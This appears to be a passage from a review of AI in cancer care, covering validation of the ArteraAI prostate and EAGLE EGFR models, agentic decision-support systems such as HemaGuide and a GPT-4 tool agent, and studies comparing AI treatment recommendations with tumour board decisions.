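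Testing for an interaction requires comparable patients with and without the treatment. If everyone in a study took hormone therapy, the men with a low prognostic score would do better than those with a high one (5% against 10%), which could be mistaken for evidence that the drug works better for them. Hospital records include untreated men, but doctors tend to give hormone therapy to those with more dangerous cancers, so the treated men may do worse for reasons unrelated to the drug. If this selection is stronger in one marker group than in the other, an interaction can appear where none exists. Random assignment removes this problem. ASCO AI in Oncology reports that Mihaela Aldea made the same point about lung cancer, saying that a predictive marker should ideally show an interaction in a randomised trial with at least two arms.

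### The ArteraAI prostate test

The predictive part of the ArteraAI Prostate Test has been tested this way. Spratt, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Predictive Model for Hormone Therapy Use in Prostate Cancer*, used biopsy slides and clinical data from 5,727 men in five randomised trials archived by the research group NRG Oncology. The software learned to recognise tissue features using data from four of the trials, then to estimate the benefit of hormone therapy using data from 2,024 men in two of those four.

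In one of those two trials every man had hormone therapy, and in the other nobody did, so any difference between the trials could have looked like an effect of the drug. The case for the test depends on the fifth trial, RTOG 9408, which the researchers held back until the model was final. That trial had randomly assigned men to radiotherapy alone or with four months of hormone therapy, and half of the 1,594 men in the analysis were followed for at least 14.9 years.

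| Result in RTOG 9408 | Men | Metastasis at 15 years, radiotherapy alone | Metastasis at 15 years, with hormone therapy | Hazard ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 543 | 14.4% | 4.0% | 0.34 (0.19–0.63) |
| Negative | 1,051 | 7.4% | 6.9% | 0.92 (0.59–1.43) |

A hazard ratio of 0.34 means metastases appeared at about a third of the rate. Doctors would have to treat about ten men with a positive result to prevent one metastasis within 15 years. The p-value for the interaction was 0.01, so a gap this large would be unlikely if the marker were unrelated to the drug's effect.

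This is good evidence, but the analysis came long after the trial, and Spratt and colleagues found no significant interaction for overall survival or survival without metastasis. The confidence interval for men with a negative result includes a benefit of up to 3.7 percentage points, so it is too strong to say that they get no benefit. Several authors worked for Artera, including the two statisticians who ran the validation.

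Artera has since built a separate model to help decide whether men with high-risk cancer need 28 months of hormone therapy or only four. *Development and Validation of an Artificial Intelligence Digital Pathology Biomarker* (Armstrong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 1,192 men from another randomised trial. The longer course lowered the 15-year risk of metastasis by 14 percentage points in men with a positive result but did not lower it in the others (interaction p = 0.04). Men with a positive result also had more than twice the others' rate of metastasis regardless of treatment, so the marker is prognostic as well as predictive.

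A prognostic score can also turn out to predict which patients benefit from a drug. *Multimodal Artificial Intelligence Prediction of Abiraterone Efficacy* applied an ArteraAI score, already known to be prognostic, to 1,137 men in two trials of abiraterone, a stronger hormone drug. Among the 268 men with the highest scores, the drug raised five-year survival without metastasis from 62% to 81%. Among the others, the rate was 82% without the drug and 84% with it (interaction p = 0.02). This was also a post hoc analysis.

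### Which ArteraAI result has approval

The US authorisation covers less than the studies do. In July 2025, the FDA (2025) authorised ArteraAI Prostate to estimate a man's ten-year risk of distant metastasis and of death from prostate cancer, but not to predict whether he would benefit from hormone therapy. The authorised software calculates its result from the slide images alone. According to the FDA's decision summary, a laboratory can enter clinical data, but these appear on the report without affecting the result.

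Artera offers the hormone therapy prediction through its laboratory test, which does use clinical data. The laboratory holds federal certification (CancerNetwork, 2026), but that is separate from FDA authorisation of the software. The National Comprehensive Cancer Network has included the test in its prostate cancer guidelines since 2024. Urology Times (2024) reported a category 2A listing, meaning the panel agreed on it without the highest level of evidence. The 2026 guidelines still include the test, according to UroToday's *APCCC 2026* (2026). An oncologist reading an ArteraAI report therefore needs to know which version produced it and whether a given line is about risk or benefit.

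Doctors and patients act on the test result. *Artificial Intelligence impact on decision-making regarding short-term ADT with prostate radiotherapy* (Wegener, Ng and colleagues, 2026) recorded the decisions of 200 Australian men and their doctors before and after they saw it. The decision changed in 27.5% of cases, nearly always away from hormone therapy. Of the 74 men who had chosen hormone therapy, 52 dropped it, and three of the other 126 took it up.

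Seventeen of the 30 men with a positive result went without hormone therapy, and most of those 17 had a low absolute risk. If a man's ten-year risk of metastasis is 2.5% and the drug cuts it by two thirds, as in RTOG 9408, about 60 men like him have to take it to prevent one metastasis. Declining is reasonable on those figures and does not contradict the prediction. However, the study had no control group, and Artera was a partner in it. It is not yet known how the men who dropped the treatment will fare.

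### New scanners, stains and populations

A model can lose accuracy when the images or patients differ from those in its training data. EAGLE's AUC ranged only from 0.870 to 0.884 when the researchers scanned slides from Mount Sinai, another New York hospital system, on three makes of scanner. Scores for individual slides were less stable, with a correlation of about 0.83 between the Philips scanner and each of the other two. Campanella and colleagues take the results as a sign of robustness, but AUC only measures how well a model ranks slides across a group. A patient whose score is near a cut-off could still get a rapid test at one hospital and not at another because the scanners differ. The FDA limited ArteraAI to the scanner it was authorised with and others that the company has assessed under an agreed plan.

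Much less is known about staining. Laboratories differ in how thickly they cut tissue and how long they leave it in the dye, so the same tumour can come out paler or darker. EAGLE's AUC was lower on slides from Gothenburg (0.772) and Munich (0.808), but these groups were small and may have differed in other ways. Image quality clearly affects the AUC, which rose from 0.860 to 0.918 when the slides with the worst artefacts were removed from a large public collection.

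EAGLE performed less well on some patients and samples. Rakaee, Nassar and colleagues (2026), in *Ancestry-Associated Performance Variability of Open-Source AI Models for EGFR Prediction*, tested it on slides from a different group of 2,098 patients in the United States and Europe. At Dana-Farber, the larger of the two sites, the AUC was 0.83 overall but 0.68 in Asian patients, 63% of whom had an EGFR mutation. The gap remained when the researchers compared groups with equal shares of mutated tumours, so the mutation's frequency did not explain it. The AUC was also low, at 0.66, in samples from the pleura, the lining around the lungs.

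Training on patients of similar ancestry may not be enough to fix this. DeepGEM, another model, was trained on Chinese patients but scored 0.52 in the same Asian patients, barely better than guessing. The Asian group had only about 95 people, so neither figure is precise.

Rakaee and colleagues also simulated the workflow from the silent trial with slightly different cut-offs. It would have avoided up to 57% of rapid tests, and 95% of negative results were correct. But sensitivity was 84%, so the workflow would have missed about one in six patients with a mutation, which a hospital could easily overlook if it looked only at the 95% figure.

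ArteraAI raises a similar concern. According to the FDA's summary, only 72 of the 886 patients in its validation were African American. Among men the software classed as low-risk, the estimated ten-year risk of metastasis was 9.0% for African American men and 2.9% for the others. With so few African American men, a handful of metastases could account for the gap, but the data do not show that "low risk" means the same for both groups.

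How often the hormone therapy marker is positive also depends on the mix of patients. It was positive in 34% of the men in RTOG 9408 but only 15% of those in the Australian study. The Australian men also had more modern radiotherapy, often at higher doses, which may reduce the benefit of adding hormone therapy.

### What the reviewer can check on the image

A pathologist can check whether a slide was fit for analysis. Under ArteraAI's authorised procedure, the pathologist picks the slide with the most aggressive-looking cancer, and someone checks that the image is sharp and shows all the tissue. The pathologist confirms that the image contains cancer before releasing the report. For EAGLE, it would help to check where the sample came from and how much tumour it contains. Its low scores for tumours that had the mutation came mainly from samples that contained loose cells or were mostly blood,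 and from tumours that looked unusual.

Many programs also produce a heat map showing which parts of the slide carried the most weight in the result. The map can reveal an obvious fault, such as a result that rests on a fold in the tissue. But EAGLE's map shows only how much weight each area had, not whether it counted for or against a mutation. In one case from the silent trial, the sample was nearly all blood. The map correctly picked out the few areas of tumour, so a pathologist who judged the result by the map would have found nothing wrong. But the researchers counted the score of 0.43 as a false negative because the tumour had an EGFR mutation.

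*Agentic systems in computational pathology* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) warns more generally that an explanation produced after a prediction may not reflect how the model reached it. Another model, also called EAGLE, calculates its result from a small number of selected tiles, so a reviewer can look at every tile it used. But *A deep learning framework for efficient pathology image analysis* acknowledges that knowing which tiles were used does not guarantee a faithful explanation of the result.

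Sequencing can later show whether a predicted mutation was present. Some of EAGLE's false positives had other alterations, such as an ERBB2 insertion or a ROS1 fusion, which are treated with different drugs.

A prediction of benefit has no such check. If a man takes hormone therapy and his cancer never spreads, it might not have spread without the drug either. The oncologist can only judge whether the trial evidence applies to him, by considering whether he resembles the men in the trial, how close his score is to the cut-off, and whether preventing metastasis is what matters most to him. At the 2026 conference that UroToday covered, the radiation oncologist Jason Efstathiou proposed that a marker should change the treatment only if it shifts the estimated benefit, the harms or the patient's preference enough to alter the decision.

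## How are genes, images and records combined into one recommendation?

A treatment plan depends on gene findings, measurements from images and the patient's history. AI agents can combine these by collecting findings from specialised programs and databases and writing one plan. The GPT-4 agent that Arsela Prelaj presented to the conference panel works this way and runs its tools directly on the images. HemaGuide, an agent for blood cancers, reads only documents and relies on guidelines and past cases.

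### The GPT-4 agent and patient X

*Development and validation of an autonomous artificial intelligence agent for clinical decision-making* (Ferber, El Nahhas and colleagues, 2025) describes how GPT-4 calls other programs and uses their results. The programs for scans and slides include MedSAM, which outlines a tumour when given its position, and models that predict KRAS and BRAF mutations and microsatellite instability. GPT-4 can also query OncoKB, search PubMed and use a calculator.

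The agent works in two stages. In the first, GPT-4 reads the case description and the question, makes a plan and picks its tools, sometimes feeding the output of one into another. In the second stage, which always runs, GPT-4 uses the case description and the tool results to split the question into up to 12 smaller ones, and searches a collection of about 6,800 medical documents for each. A ranking program keeps the ten most relevant passages per question. GPT-4 then writes the answer, with a citation for every sentence or two, and compares each statement with the passages it retrieved.

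Patient X, one of the fictional test cases, went through both stages. The case description listed two gene alterations, BRAF V600E and a fusion of the genes CD74 and ROS1. GPT-4 used MedSAM to outline the tumour on images from two dates and calculated that its area had grown 3.89-fold. It also looked up both alterations in OncoKB, searched for papers and ran the slide models. The agent's final answer included a note that the reported mutations and the tool results disagreed, a recommendation for a confirmatory genetic test, and treatment options that depended on the result of that test.

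That is a sensible way to handle a conflict. But the researchers had prompted GPT-4 to use tools, so this case doesn't show that GPT-4 would have checked the mutations unasked.

The RECIST cut-offs apply to a tumour's diameter, not its area or volume. Patient X's cancer had clearly progressed, because the tumour's diameter had roughly doubled if it kept its shape. But a tumour whose area has grown by 20% is less than 10% wider, so a program that applied the 20% cut-off for progression to areas would report progression too early.

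### Scores on 20 simulated patients

Four clinicians with expertise in oncology marked the agent's answers. The majority decided, and ties went to the less favourable mark.

| What the clinicians counted | Result | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Required tool calls that the agent made | 56 of 64 | 87.5% |
| Correct statements | 223 of 245 | 91.0% |
| Incorrect but harmless statements | 16 of 245 | 6.5% |
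| Potentially harmful statements | 6 of 245 | 2.4% |
| Citations that supported the statement | 194 of 257 | 75.5% |
| Expected items that the answers covered | 95 of 109 | 87.2% |

The last row measures completeness, though the paper's abstract calls it decision-making accuracy. The clinicians listed the treatments and tests they expected for each patient, as specifically as they could, then checked whether the answer named them. GPT-4 without tools or retrieval named only 30.3% of these. Much of that gap probably comes from its limited access to data. Without tools, it could not measure the tumour on the images, so it had little chance of working out whether the cancer had grown.

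A complete answer can still include harmful advice, such as a suboptimal or contraindicated treatment. Six statements among 20 patients were harmful, which would be a lot in a clinic. Of the 63 faulty citations, 59 were irrelevant to the statements they were meant to support and four conflicted with them.

People had also done some of the hardest work beforehand. A radiologist had picked most of the images, one or two slices per patient, and the case descriptions gave the positions of the tumours that MedSAM had to outline. The slides came from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection that Ferber and colleagues had also used to train and test the slide models, so those models may do worse on slides from another hospital. Each case had only one scored run.

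The version of GPT-4 tested dates from January 2024 and is now old, so its scores are a poor guide to what an agent with a current model would achieve. The agent's design is still in use. Ferber and colleagues also tried two open models. Llama-3 70B completed 39.1% of the required tool calls and invented tumour locations, and Mixtral 8x7B completed only 7.8%.

### HemaGuide's three routes

*Clinical decision support in hematological malignancies using a case-grounded AI agent* (Zoller, Kalz and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that starts from the Word document that doctors at Heidelberg University Hospital write for a tumour board. A language model sorts the document's contents into nine sections, such as the diagnosis and the clinical history, and lists each earlier treatment. The system then uses fixed rules to work out the patient's risk group, because the one in the document may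 be missing or outdated. The language model also rewrites the clinical question to include the relevant history, other illnesses and the patient's preferences, and labels the case as, for example, a first diagnosis or a relapse.

HemaGuide then sends the case down one of three routes. Cases with molecular test results go to the molecular route automatically. For the rest, the language model chooses between a guideline route and one that draws on similar past cases.

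- **Guideline route.** The language model receives a flowchart for the patient's disease, based on guidelines and the hospital's own procedures. It has to record which branches it followed, so a reviewer can trace the same path.
- **Similar-case route.** HemaGuide searches more than 2,000 tumour board cases from 2024 and 2025 for patients with a similar history, and the language model re-ranks the results by earlier treatment. It adds journal papers and conference abstracts, then writes a recommendation with the flowchart also in view. If the searches find nothing relevant, the output includes a warning that no evidence supports the answer.
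- **Molecular route.** HemaGuide scores each variant with a published points system. Ten points or more make it oncogenic, six to nine likely oncogenic, and zero to five a variant of unknown significance. Only the oncogenic and likely oncogenic variants trigger a search for papers.

The molecular route put 56 of 70 test variants in the same category as the reference. It never classed a variant as benign when experts had called it oncogenic.

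One of the paper's examples shows why a reviewer should still read the evidence. A patient with plasma cell leukaemia had the BRAF variant N581I. HemaGuide gave the variant nine points, found a trial that combined a BRAF inhibitor with a MEK inhibitor, and produced a recommendation that matched the tumour board's. But the trial tested the drugs in multiple myeloma with BRAF V600E, a different mutation in a related cancer. The recommendation may well have been reasonable for someone who had run out of options. To judge that, a doctor needs to see the patient's exact variant next to the mutation the trial required.

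### HemaGuide's results

Zoller and colleagues mainly measured concordance, the share of cases in which the recommendation matched the tumour board's decision. Two haematologists scored the recommendations out of ten, with up to four points for the drugs, two for the aim of treatment, and four for dosing and the patient's risks. A score of eight or more counted as a match, so a recommendation could match with only half the points for drugs if it got full points for everything else.

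Concordance was 81.8% on 555 cases from a hospital in Munich. It was highest for myeloma and related diseases (90.9%) and lower for lymphomas (79.2%). The researchers had left out another 150 cases, mostly because diagnostic information was missing or the case was only about images. They also left out 22 cases in which the board decided to enrol the patient in a trial.

In a one-month silent trial at Heidelberg, HemaGuide processed each case the day before the board met, and the board did not see the output. Its recommendations matched the board's in 53 of 64 cases (82.8%). With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 72% to 90%. The paper calls the cases unselected, but 28 of the 92 consecutive cases were excluded because they did not meet the criteria.

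Across all the tests, HemaGuide invented a drug, a clinical fact or a past treatment in only 2 of 664 cases, but it can make other errors without inventing anything. Alternative regimens that guidelines also support made up 57.3% of the mismatches in the Munich cases and 36.4% (four of 11) in the silent trial. The paper's other categories of mismatch include overtreatment, undertreatment, staging errors and missed contraindications.

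Zoller and colleagues also ran a simulated study in which four residents (doctors still in specialist training) assessed 30 complex cases with or without HemaGuide. The residents matched the board in about 60% of cases without HemaGuide. With it, they came close to the three senior physicians in the study and sometimes did better. But on a similar set of complex cases, HemaGuide by itself was right in roughly 77% to 85% of cases, depending on the disease. A resident who copied its answers would have improved about as much, so the result is weak evidence of how well the residents judged those answers.

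The team is preparing a clinical trial to test whether HemaGuide improves care and long-term outcomes, according to the German Cancer Research Center (DKFZ) statement *New AI System Provides Treatment Recommendations for Complex Blood Cancers*.

### Do more agents and tools help?

In HemaGuide, the benefit of each component depended on the case. Zoller and colleagues switched components on and off for 15 cases, five per route. The language model alone matched the board's recommendation in none of them, and the full system matched it in 13. The flowchart was enough to match the board in all five guideline cases, but in only one of the five on the similar-case route. Matches on that route rose to four of five only when the system used past cases, papers and the rewritten question together. The groups are very small, but the pattern fits the known limits of guidelines.

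A larger comparison found less consistent gains. Almeida, Borges and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic systems for breast cancer treatment recommendations*, tested seven set-ups on 72 real cases from a private clinic in Curitiba, Brazil. Each case had its own list of criteria, each worth −10 to +10 points. An answer's score is the points it earns, minus any penalties, divided by the maximum possible. For example, an answer that earns 70 of 100 possible points but loses ten for an unsafe suggestion scores 0.60.

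Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest, at 0.594, in a set-up where the model creates its own subagents and a fact checker reviews the draft. The table gives approximate scores for four other models, calculated by adding the paper's figures for drug treatment, surgery, radiotherapy and further tests.

| Set-up | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.405 | 0.492 | 0.524 | 0.527 |
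| Web search | 0.393 | 0.495 | 0.570 | 0.569 |
| PubMed search | 0.362 | 0.501 | 0.548 | 0.564 |
| PubMed search with full papers | 0.399 | 0.504 | 0.545 | Not tested |
| Four specialist agents | 0.469 | 0.465 | 0.519 | Not tested |
| Four specialist agents, fact checker | 0.405 | 0.486 | 0.584 | Not tested |
| Self-created agents, fact checker | 0.431 | 0.513 | 0.581 | 0.577 |

For Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.5, web search alone gave most of the improvement. Splitting the work among four specialists without a fact checker slightly lowered the scores of the two newer Gemini models but helped Gemini 2.5 Flash, the oldest model. Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse with PubMed search than with no tools. Almeida and colleagues suggest that weaker models have trouble writing good queries and judging the results. Many of the differences are small compared with the uncertainty (about 0.025 for the best score),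 so I would not put much weight on any single score.

The scoring also has weaknesses. Gemini 3.5 Flash, one of the models being tested, wrote the criteria with access to the clinic's actual decisions, and a language model did the marking. A score of 0.594 therefore does not mean that 59% of the recommendations were right.

An oncologist closely read ten answers from Gemini 3.5 Flash with self-created agents and a fact checker, one of the best combinations, and found 75 errors. These included 15 wrong or imprecise recommendations, 12 missing ones and 17 wrong justifications for sound advice. Checking every claim took an average of 1 hour and 35 minutes per case, at least three times as long as a Stanford clinician spends preparing a case for the tumour board. A doctor in a normal clinic cannot check a long AI-written plan this thoroughly.

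Some multi-agent systems clearly beat a single agent. *CoMMa* (2026) reports that its specialist agents raised the accuracy of treatment recommendations for liver cancer from 0.690 to 0.795, using Llama 3.1 70B throughout. How a system uses its tools may matter more than how many it has. In *LesionAgent*, Rokuss, Valanarasu and colleagues (2026) gave the same language model and image programs to a general coding agent and to their own agent for reading CT scans. The coding agent scored 41% and theirs scored 78% on a measure of tumour detection that penalises both misses and false finds. Their agent keeps a list of every tumour across visits and follows set procedures for checking each one.

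Extra agents can also be used to stop a recommendation. *TumorBoard* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for brain tumours. Specialist agents enter claims and their evidence in a shared ledger, and a critic looks for contradictions. A "safety governor" then releases the recommendation, qualifies it, blocks it or defers the case to a person. When the researchers deleted a decisive finding from the record, the system deferred 84.2% of cases and gave a harmful recommendation in 5.8%. The governor increased unnecessary deferrals by 4.3 percentage points.

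*Agentic AI in medicine* (2026), a review, recommends that systems proposing treatments behave this way, referring a case to people when the evidence is insufficient or conflicting. But the evidence for this system is weak. It was tested on public data and written vignettes, and its paper does not name the language model. The paper also gives two rates of harmful recommendations, 6.8% and 11.7%, for what appears to be the same system without the governor. The full system's rate was 3.9%, so the governor may have reduced the rate by either 2.9 or 7.8 percentage points.

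### Preparing the case without recommending

*Demo* (Blondeel, Preston and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's Healthcare Agent Orchestrator, in which an orchestrating agent can call on others for radiology, pathology, clinical trials and patient history. The researchers tested only the patient-history agent, which writes a summary and a timeline with links to the source records but does not propose a treatment.

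They compared the agent's summaries with those that doctors had given at tumour boards for 71 patients. The agent's summaries included 94% of the important facts, counting facts that were only partly there. A stricter score, which seems to give half credit for partial matches, was 0.84. If so, about three quarters of the important facts were there in full. Telling the agent what a tumour board needs, such as dated test results and the response to each treatment, had raised the stricter score from 0.66 without adding any agents.

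A summary is easier to check than a plan, because the board can look up each fact in the record. With only a summary, the board also has to work out the treatment itself. But if the summary leaves out a heart condition, the board may choose a drug that damages the heart, and nothing in the summary would prompt anyone to check the record. The errors in this test included omissions, events placed at the wrong time and conclusions that the records did not support.

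### How an early misreading reaches the final plan

Later steps in these systems usually treat the output of earlier ones as fact. For example, in CT follow-up, a detection program might miss a small tumour on the first scan and find it on the second. A system using fixed rules would then record a new tumour, which counts as progression under RECIST, and the oncologist might stop a drug that is working.

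When Rokuss and colleagues linked their image programs by fixed rules, the chain wrongly reported progression at 33 of 56 follow-ups. Their agent, using the same programs, did so at two. Before accepting a tumour as new, the agent checks the same position on the first scan. It also has a second program redraw each outline, and compares the two outlines if their lengths differ by more than 30% or 5 mm, whichever is larger. A fixed program, rather than the language model, does the arithmetic and applies the RECIST rules.

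An error can be harder to spot once the system has added citations. For example, a slide model in the GPT-4 agent might wrongly report microsatellite instability. The second stage builds its searches partly from tool results, so it would look for guidance on tumours with instability and find passages that recommend immunotherapy. The plan could then propose immunotherapy with real, relevant and accurate citations. A reviewer could check every citation without finding the mistake, but a laboratory test for mismatch repair would probably expose it.

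Records cause the same problem. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), 33 of 469 answers (7.0%) that an agent drew from patients' records contained clinically significant errors. If HemaGuide's first step overlooked a past treatment, the system might treat the case as a first diagnosis and use the guideline route, which could recommend a drug that has already failed. On the similar-case route, the search would favour patients at an earlier stage of treatment, and the boards' decisions for those patients would seem to support the wrong choice.

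### Which intermediate outputs the reviewer needs

To catch these errors, the reviewer needs to see what each step passed on to the next, as well as the final plan and its references.

| Step | What to show the reviewer | Error it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the record | Diagnosis, stage, other illnesses and each past treatment, linked to the source | A drug that the patient has already had |
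| Measuring scans | Outlines on both scans, side by side | A "new" tumour that was there before |
| Finding mutations | The exact variant, and whether a laboratory sequenced it or a model predicted it from a slide | A treatment based on an unconfirmed prediction |
| Choosing a route | The route and the flowchart branches followed | A relapse treated as a first diagnosis |
| Looking up evidence | The passages, trials and past cases used | A trial that required a different mutation |

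Current systems provide some of this. Rokuss and colleagues' agent labels every tumour on the scans and saves each tumour's outline from every visit. HemaGuide logs its tool calls, the past cases it retrieved and how similar they were. Ferber and colleagues point out that doctors can inspect the output of each tool separately.

The top of the table is the sensible place to start checking, because a wrong fact there can undermine everything below it. Comparing a list of past treatments with the record also takes less time than checking every claim in a long plan.

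Skipped steps are harder to review because they leave no output. The GPT-4 agent did not make eight of the 64 tool calls its cases required, and a plan can read well without them. The reviewer therefore also needs a list of the tests and tools the system did not use and the information it could not find.

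## How often do AI recommendations match those of tumour boards?

Most evidence on AI treatment advice comes from comparing it with a tumour board's decisions for the same patients. In recent studies, concordance ranged from 38% to 93%. Much of that variation comes from which patients the researchers chose and what they counted as a match. Both issues were already present in studies of Watson for Oncology, an IBM product that hospitals in several countries tried in the 2010s.

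### Watson for Oncology

Watson took a patient's details and sorted possible treatments into "recommended", "for consideration" and "not recommended". By the end of 2015, IBM had fed it nearly 15 million pages of medical text, according to *The impact of artificial intelligence in medicine*. But its recommendations came from doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering, who trained it how to treat patients with particular characteristics, and not from anything the software had worked out from those pages. A hospital elsewhere that used Watson was therefore largely getting one New York hospital's opinion.

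The best-known result came from Manipal Hospitals in India. Hagen, covering a 2016 breast cancer conference, reported that Watson's recommendations matched the tumour board's for 90% of 638 patients. The researchers counted a match if Watson put the board's choice in either of its first two groups. Medical Xpress (2016) gave much lower figures for the same work: nearly 80% for cancers that had not spread, 45% for metastatic cancers and 35% for HER2-negative cancers, which have more treatment options. Those figures are too low to average 90%, so they probably count only the treatments that Watson "recommended".

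Somashekhar, Sepúlveda and colleagues, some of them IBM employees, later published the Manipal results in *Watson for Oncology and breast cancer treatment recommendations*. Other studies often used the same lenient rule. *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) pooled nine of these studies and also used it.

Results from other countries varied widely. In Thailand, Watson matched doctors in 91% of lung cancers but 76% of breast cancers, according to *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence*. In China it matched them in 79% of breast cancers, and money was the main reason for disagreement. The review *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making* found agreement ranging from 23.2% to 95.8% across 26 studies. Agreement was generally lower for advanced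 cancers, for older patients, and where doctors could not easily get the drugs Watson recommended.

In a Korean study, one local treatment practice lowered concordance. Park and Chae (2023), in *The Fidelity of Artificial Intelligence to Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations*, compared Watson's recommendations with a board's decisions for 322 patients with stomach cancer. Concordance was 87.0%, or 73.0% if only "recommended" treatments counted. In stage IV it was 45.8%. In all 26 stage IV mismatches, the board had chosen the drug S-1 with cisplatin, a common combination in Korea and Japan. Watson did not offer it because US guidelines still classed S-1 as experimental. If Watson had included that regimen, overall concordance would have been about 95%.

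The 96.9% agreement in stage I is less impressive than it looks, because the board chose monitoring alone after surgery for 160 of the 163 patients. A program that always recommended monitoring alone would have matched the board in 98% of cases.

By then Watson was in trouble. An investigation by the health news site STAT, republished by KQED, found that only a few dozen hospitals had adopted it, and that doctors abroad complained of a bias towards American patients and methods. In 2018 STAT reported on internal IBM slides that described "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations". KFF Health News' *Supercomputer Watson Gave Erroneous And Unsafe Cancer Treatment Advice For Patients* says the slides attributed the problems largely to Watson's training, which had used a small number of invented cases.

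According to Advisory Board (2018), Memorial Sloan Kettering replied that the unsafe advice had come up in system testing and had not gone to patients. IBM also disputed STAT's account, and Morris (2018) noted that no patients had been harmed. Manipal ended its contract in December 2018. In 2022 IBM sold much of its Watson Health division to the investment firm Francisco Partners, which renamed the business Merative.

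The unsafe examples are consistent with high concordance. At 90% concordance, the AI's recommendation still differs from the tumour board's for one patient in ten, and the percentage does not measure how bad the advice was for that patient.

### Studies from 2025 and 2026

Researchers now mostly test general language models such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The simplest method is to sort treatments into a few categories and check whether the model and the board chose the same one. *Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology* (Jo, Chong and colleagues, 2026) used five categories for cancers of the bile ducts and pancreas. It compared only the first step of each plan, so chemotherapy followed by surgery did not match immediate surgery.

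*Large Language Models for Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Decision-Making in Primary Liver Tumors* (Palzer, Genchev and colleagues, 2026) also compared categories, for cancers that start in the liver or bile ducts. *Assessment of Large Language Models in Colorectal Cancer Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Decision-Making* (Farzaliyeva, Ramazanoglu and colleagues, 2026) used six categories for colorectal cancer, and two senior board members then compared the details.

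Some studies measured agreement differently. *ChatGPT concordance with guidelines and tumour board treatment recommendations in gastrointestinal cancer* (Krollmann, Hunger and colleagues, 2026) mainly compared ChatGPT with German guidelines instead of the board, and required details such as the type and length of treatment to match. In a blinded study at a hospital in Hyderabad, India, ChatGPT and the board assessed 106 patients in parallel. According to ESMO Daily Reporter's *Is artificial intelligence a reliable partner for multidisciplinary tumour boards?*, the investigators scored agreement on the main question from 0 to 2.

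Agreement with molecular tumour boards is harder to score because the boards may propose several drugs or none. *Large language model processing capabilities of ChatGPT 4.0* (Schmutz, Sommer and colleagues, 2025) therefore compared how many treatments ChatGPT and a board in Augsburg, Germany, suggested, and how good the evidence for them was.

| Study | Cancer | Cases | Model | What counted as a match | Result |
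|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farzaliyeva and colleagues | Colorectal | 300 | Gemini 2.5 with guidelines | Same category out of six | 85.0% |
| Farzaliyeva and colleagues | Colorectal | 300 | MedGemma 27B without guidelines | Same category out of six | 70.3% or 73.5%, depending on settings |
| Jo and colleagues | Bile ducts and pancreas | 107 | GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Same first step out of five | 72.9%, 68.2%, 67.3%, 48.6% |
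| Palzer and colleagues | Bile ducts | 50 | GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Same treatment category | 80%, 56% |
| Palzer and colleagues | Liver (hepatocellular carcinoma) | 50 | GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Same treatment category | 66%, 38% |
| Krollmann and colleagues | Pancreas, stomach and bowel, after surgery | 30 | GPT-5.4 with guidelines | Same strategy and details as the German guideline | 70% |
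| Hyderabad study, in ESMO Daily Reporter | 21 tumour sites | 106 | GPT-4 or GPT-5 | Score of 2 (full), 1 (partial) or 0 | 54.7% full, 33% partial, 12.3% none |
| Schmutz and colleagues | Various, at a molecular tumour board | 20 | ChatGPT 4.0 | No match rate | Median of 3 treatments per patient, against the board's 1 |

HemaGuide's 82% for blood cancers would be near the top of this table, but the rows are not a ranking. The Hyderabad result looks far worse than Gemini's 85.0% in colorectal cancer, but the rates of outright disagreement were similar, at 12.3% in Hyderabad and 10.7% in the colorectal study when its board members compared details. The results differ mainly in how many cases the investigators placed between agreement and outright disagreement.

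A high match rate can also occur when a board usually makes the same choice. In the study by Jo and colleagues, the board chose chemotherapy for 77 of the 107 patients. A program that always answered "chemotherapy" would have matched the board for more patients than three of the four models did, and for one fewer than GPT-4o. Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement expected by chance (0 is no better than chance, 1 is perfect), was only 0.43 for GPT-4o and 0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

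A model may also answer the same case differently when asked again. Jo and colleagues entered every case four times, each in a new session. Gemini 3 Pro's later answers differed from its first in 12.8% of cases on average, and GPT-4o's in 30.2%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched the board in 48.6% of cases on its first answer, but in 66.3% when the researchers used its most frequent answer and left out ties. Gemini 3 Pro rose from third place to first by that method, with 74.5%. A busy doctor will probably ask only once, so the first-answer figures are closer to ordinary use.

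Palzer and colleagues asked each model only once per patient and entered all the cases in one long chat, where earlier patients could have influenced later answers. The gap between their two models is wide, but much of it reflects caution, since 19 of Claude's 22 mismatches in bile duct cancer were recommendations for further tests. Nineteen of the 50 patients had no tissue confirmation of their cancer, so some of these recommendations may have been reasonable, but each lowered concordance as much as recommending the wrong operation would have.

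### Where agreement is high and where it falls

Agreement is highest when the cancer is at an early stage and a guideline gives a clear answer. Krollmann and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 followed the guideline in all ten patients with stage I disease, five of ten with stage II, six of eight with stage III and neither of the two with stage IV, though these groups are very small. In the much larger colorectal study, Gemini also disagreed with the board more often in stage IV, and most often when a cancer had come back.

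Guidelines are less helpful for a patient whose cancer has returned, because the next step depends on how well earlier treatment worked and how well the patient tolerated it. Jo and colleagues found that all four models failed to match the board's decision for 17 patients. The odds of this were about five times as high for patients whose cancer had returned or who were already on treatment. The odds were also higher when the board had low confidence in its decision, though only seven patients were in that group. Another board might also have disagreed with some of these decisions.

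AI models and tumour boards often disagree about surgery when it is unclear whether a tumour can be removed. This often depends on how the tumour touches nearby blood vessels, which the board judges from scans, but the models had only written summaries. In the study by Jo and colleagues, all 17 complete misses involved patients whose tumours were removable or borderline, and none were among the 31 patients whose tumours were clearly impossible to remove.

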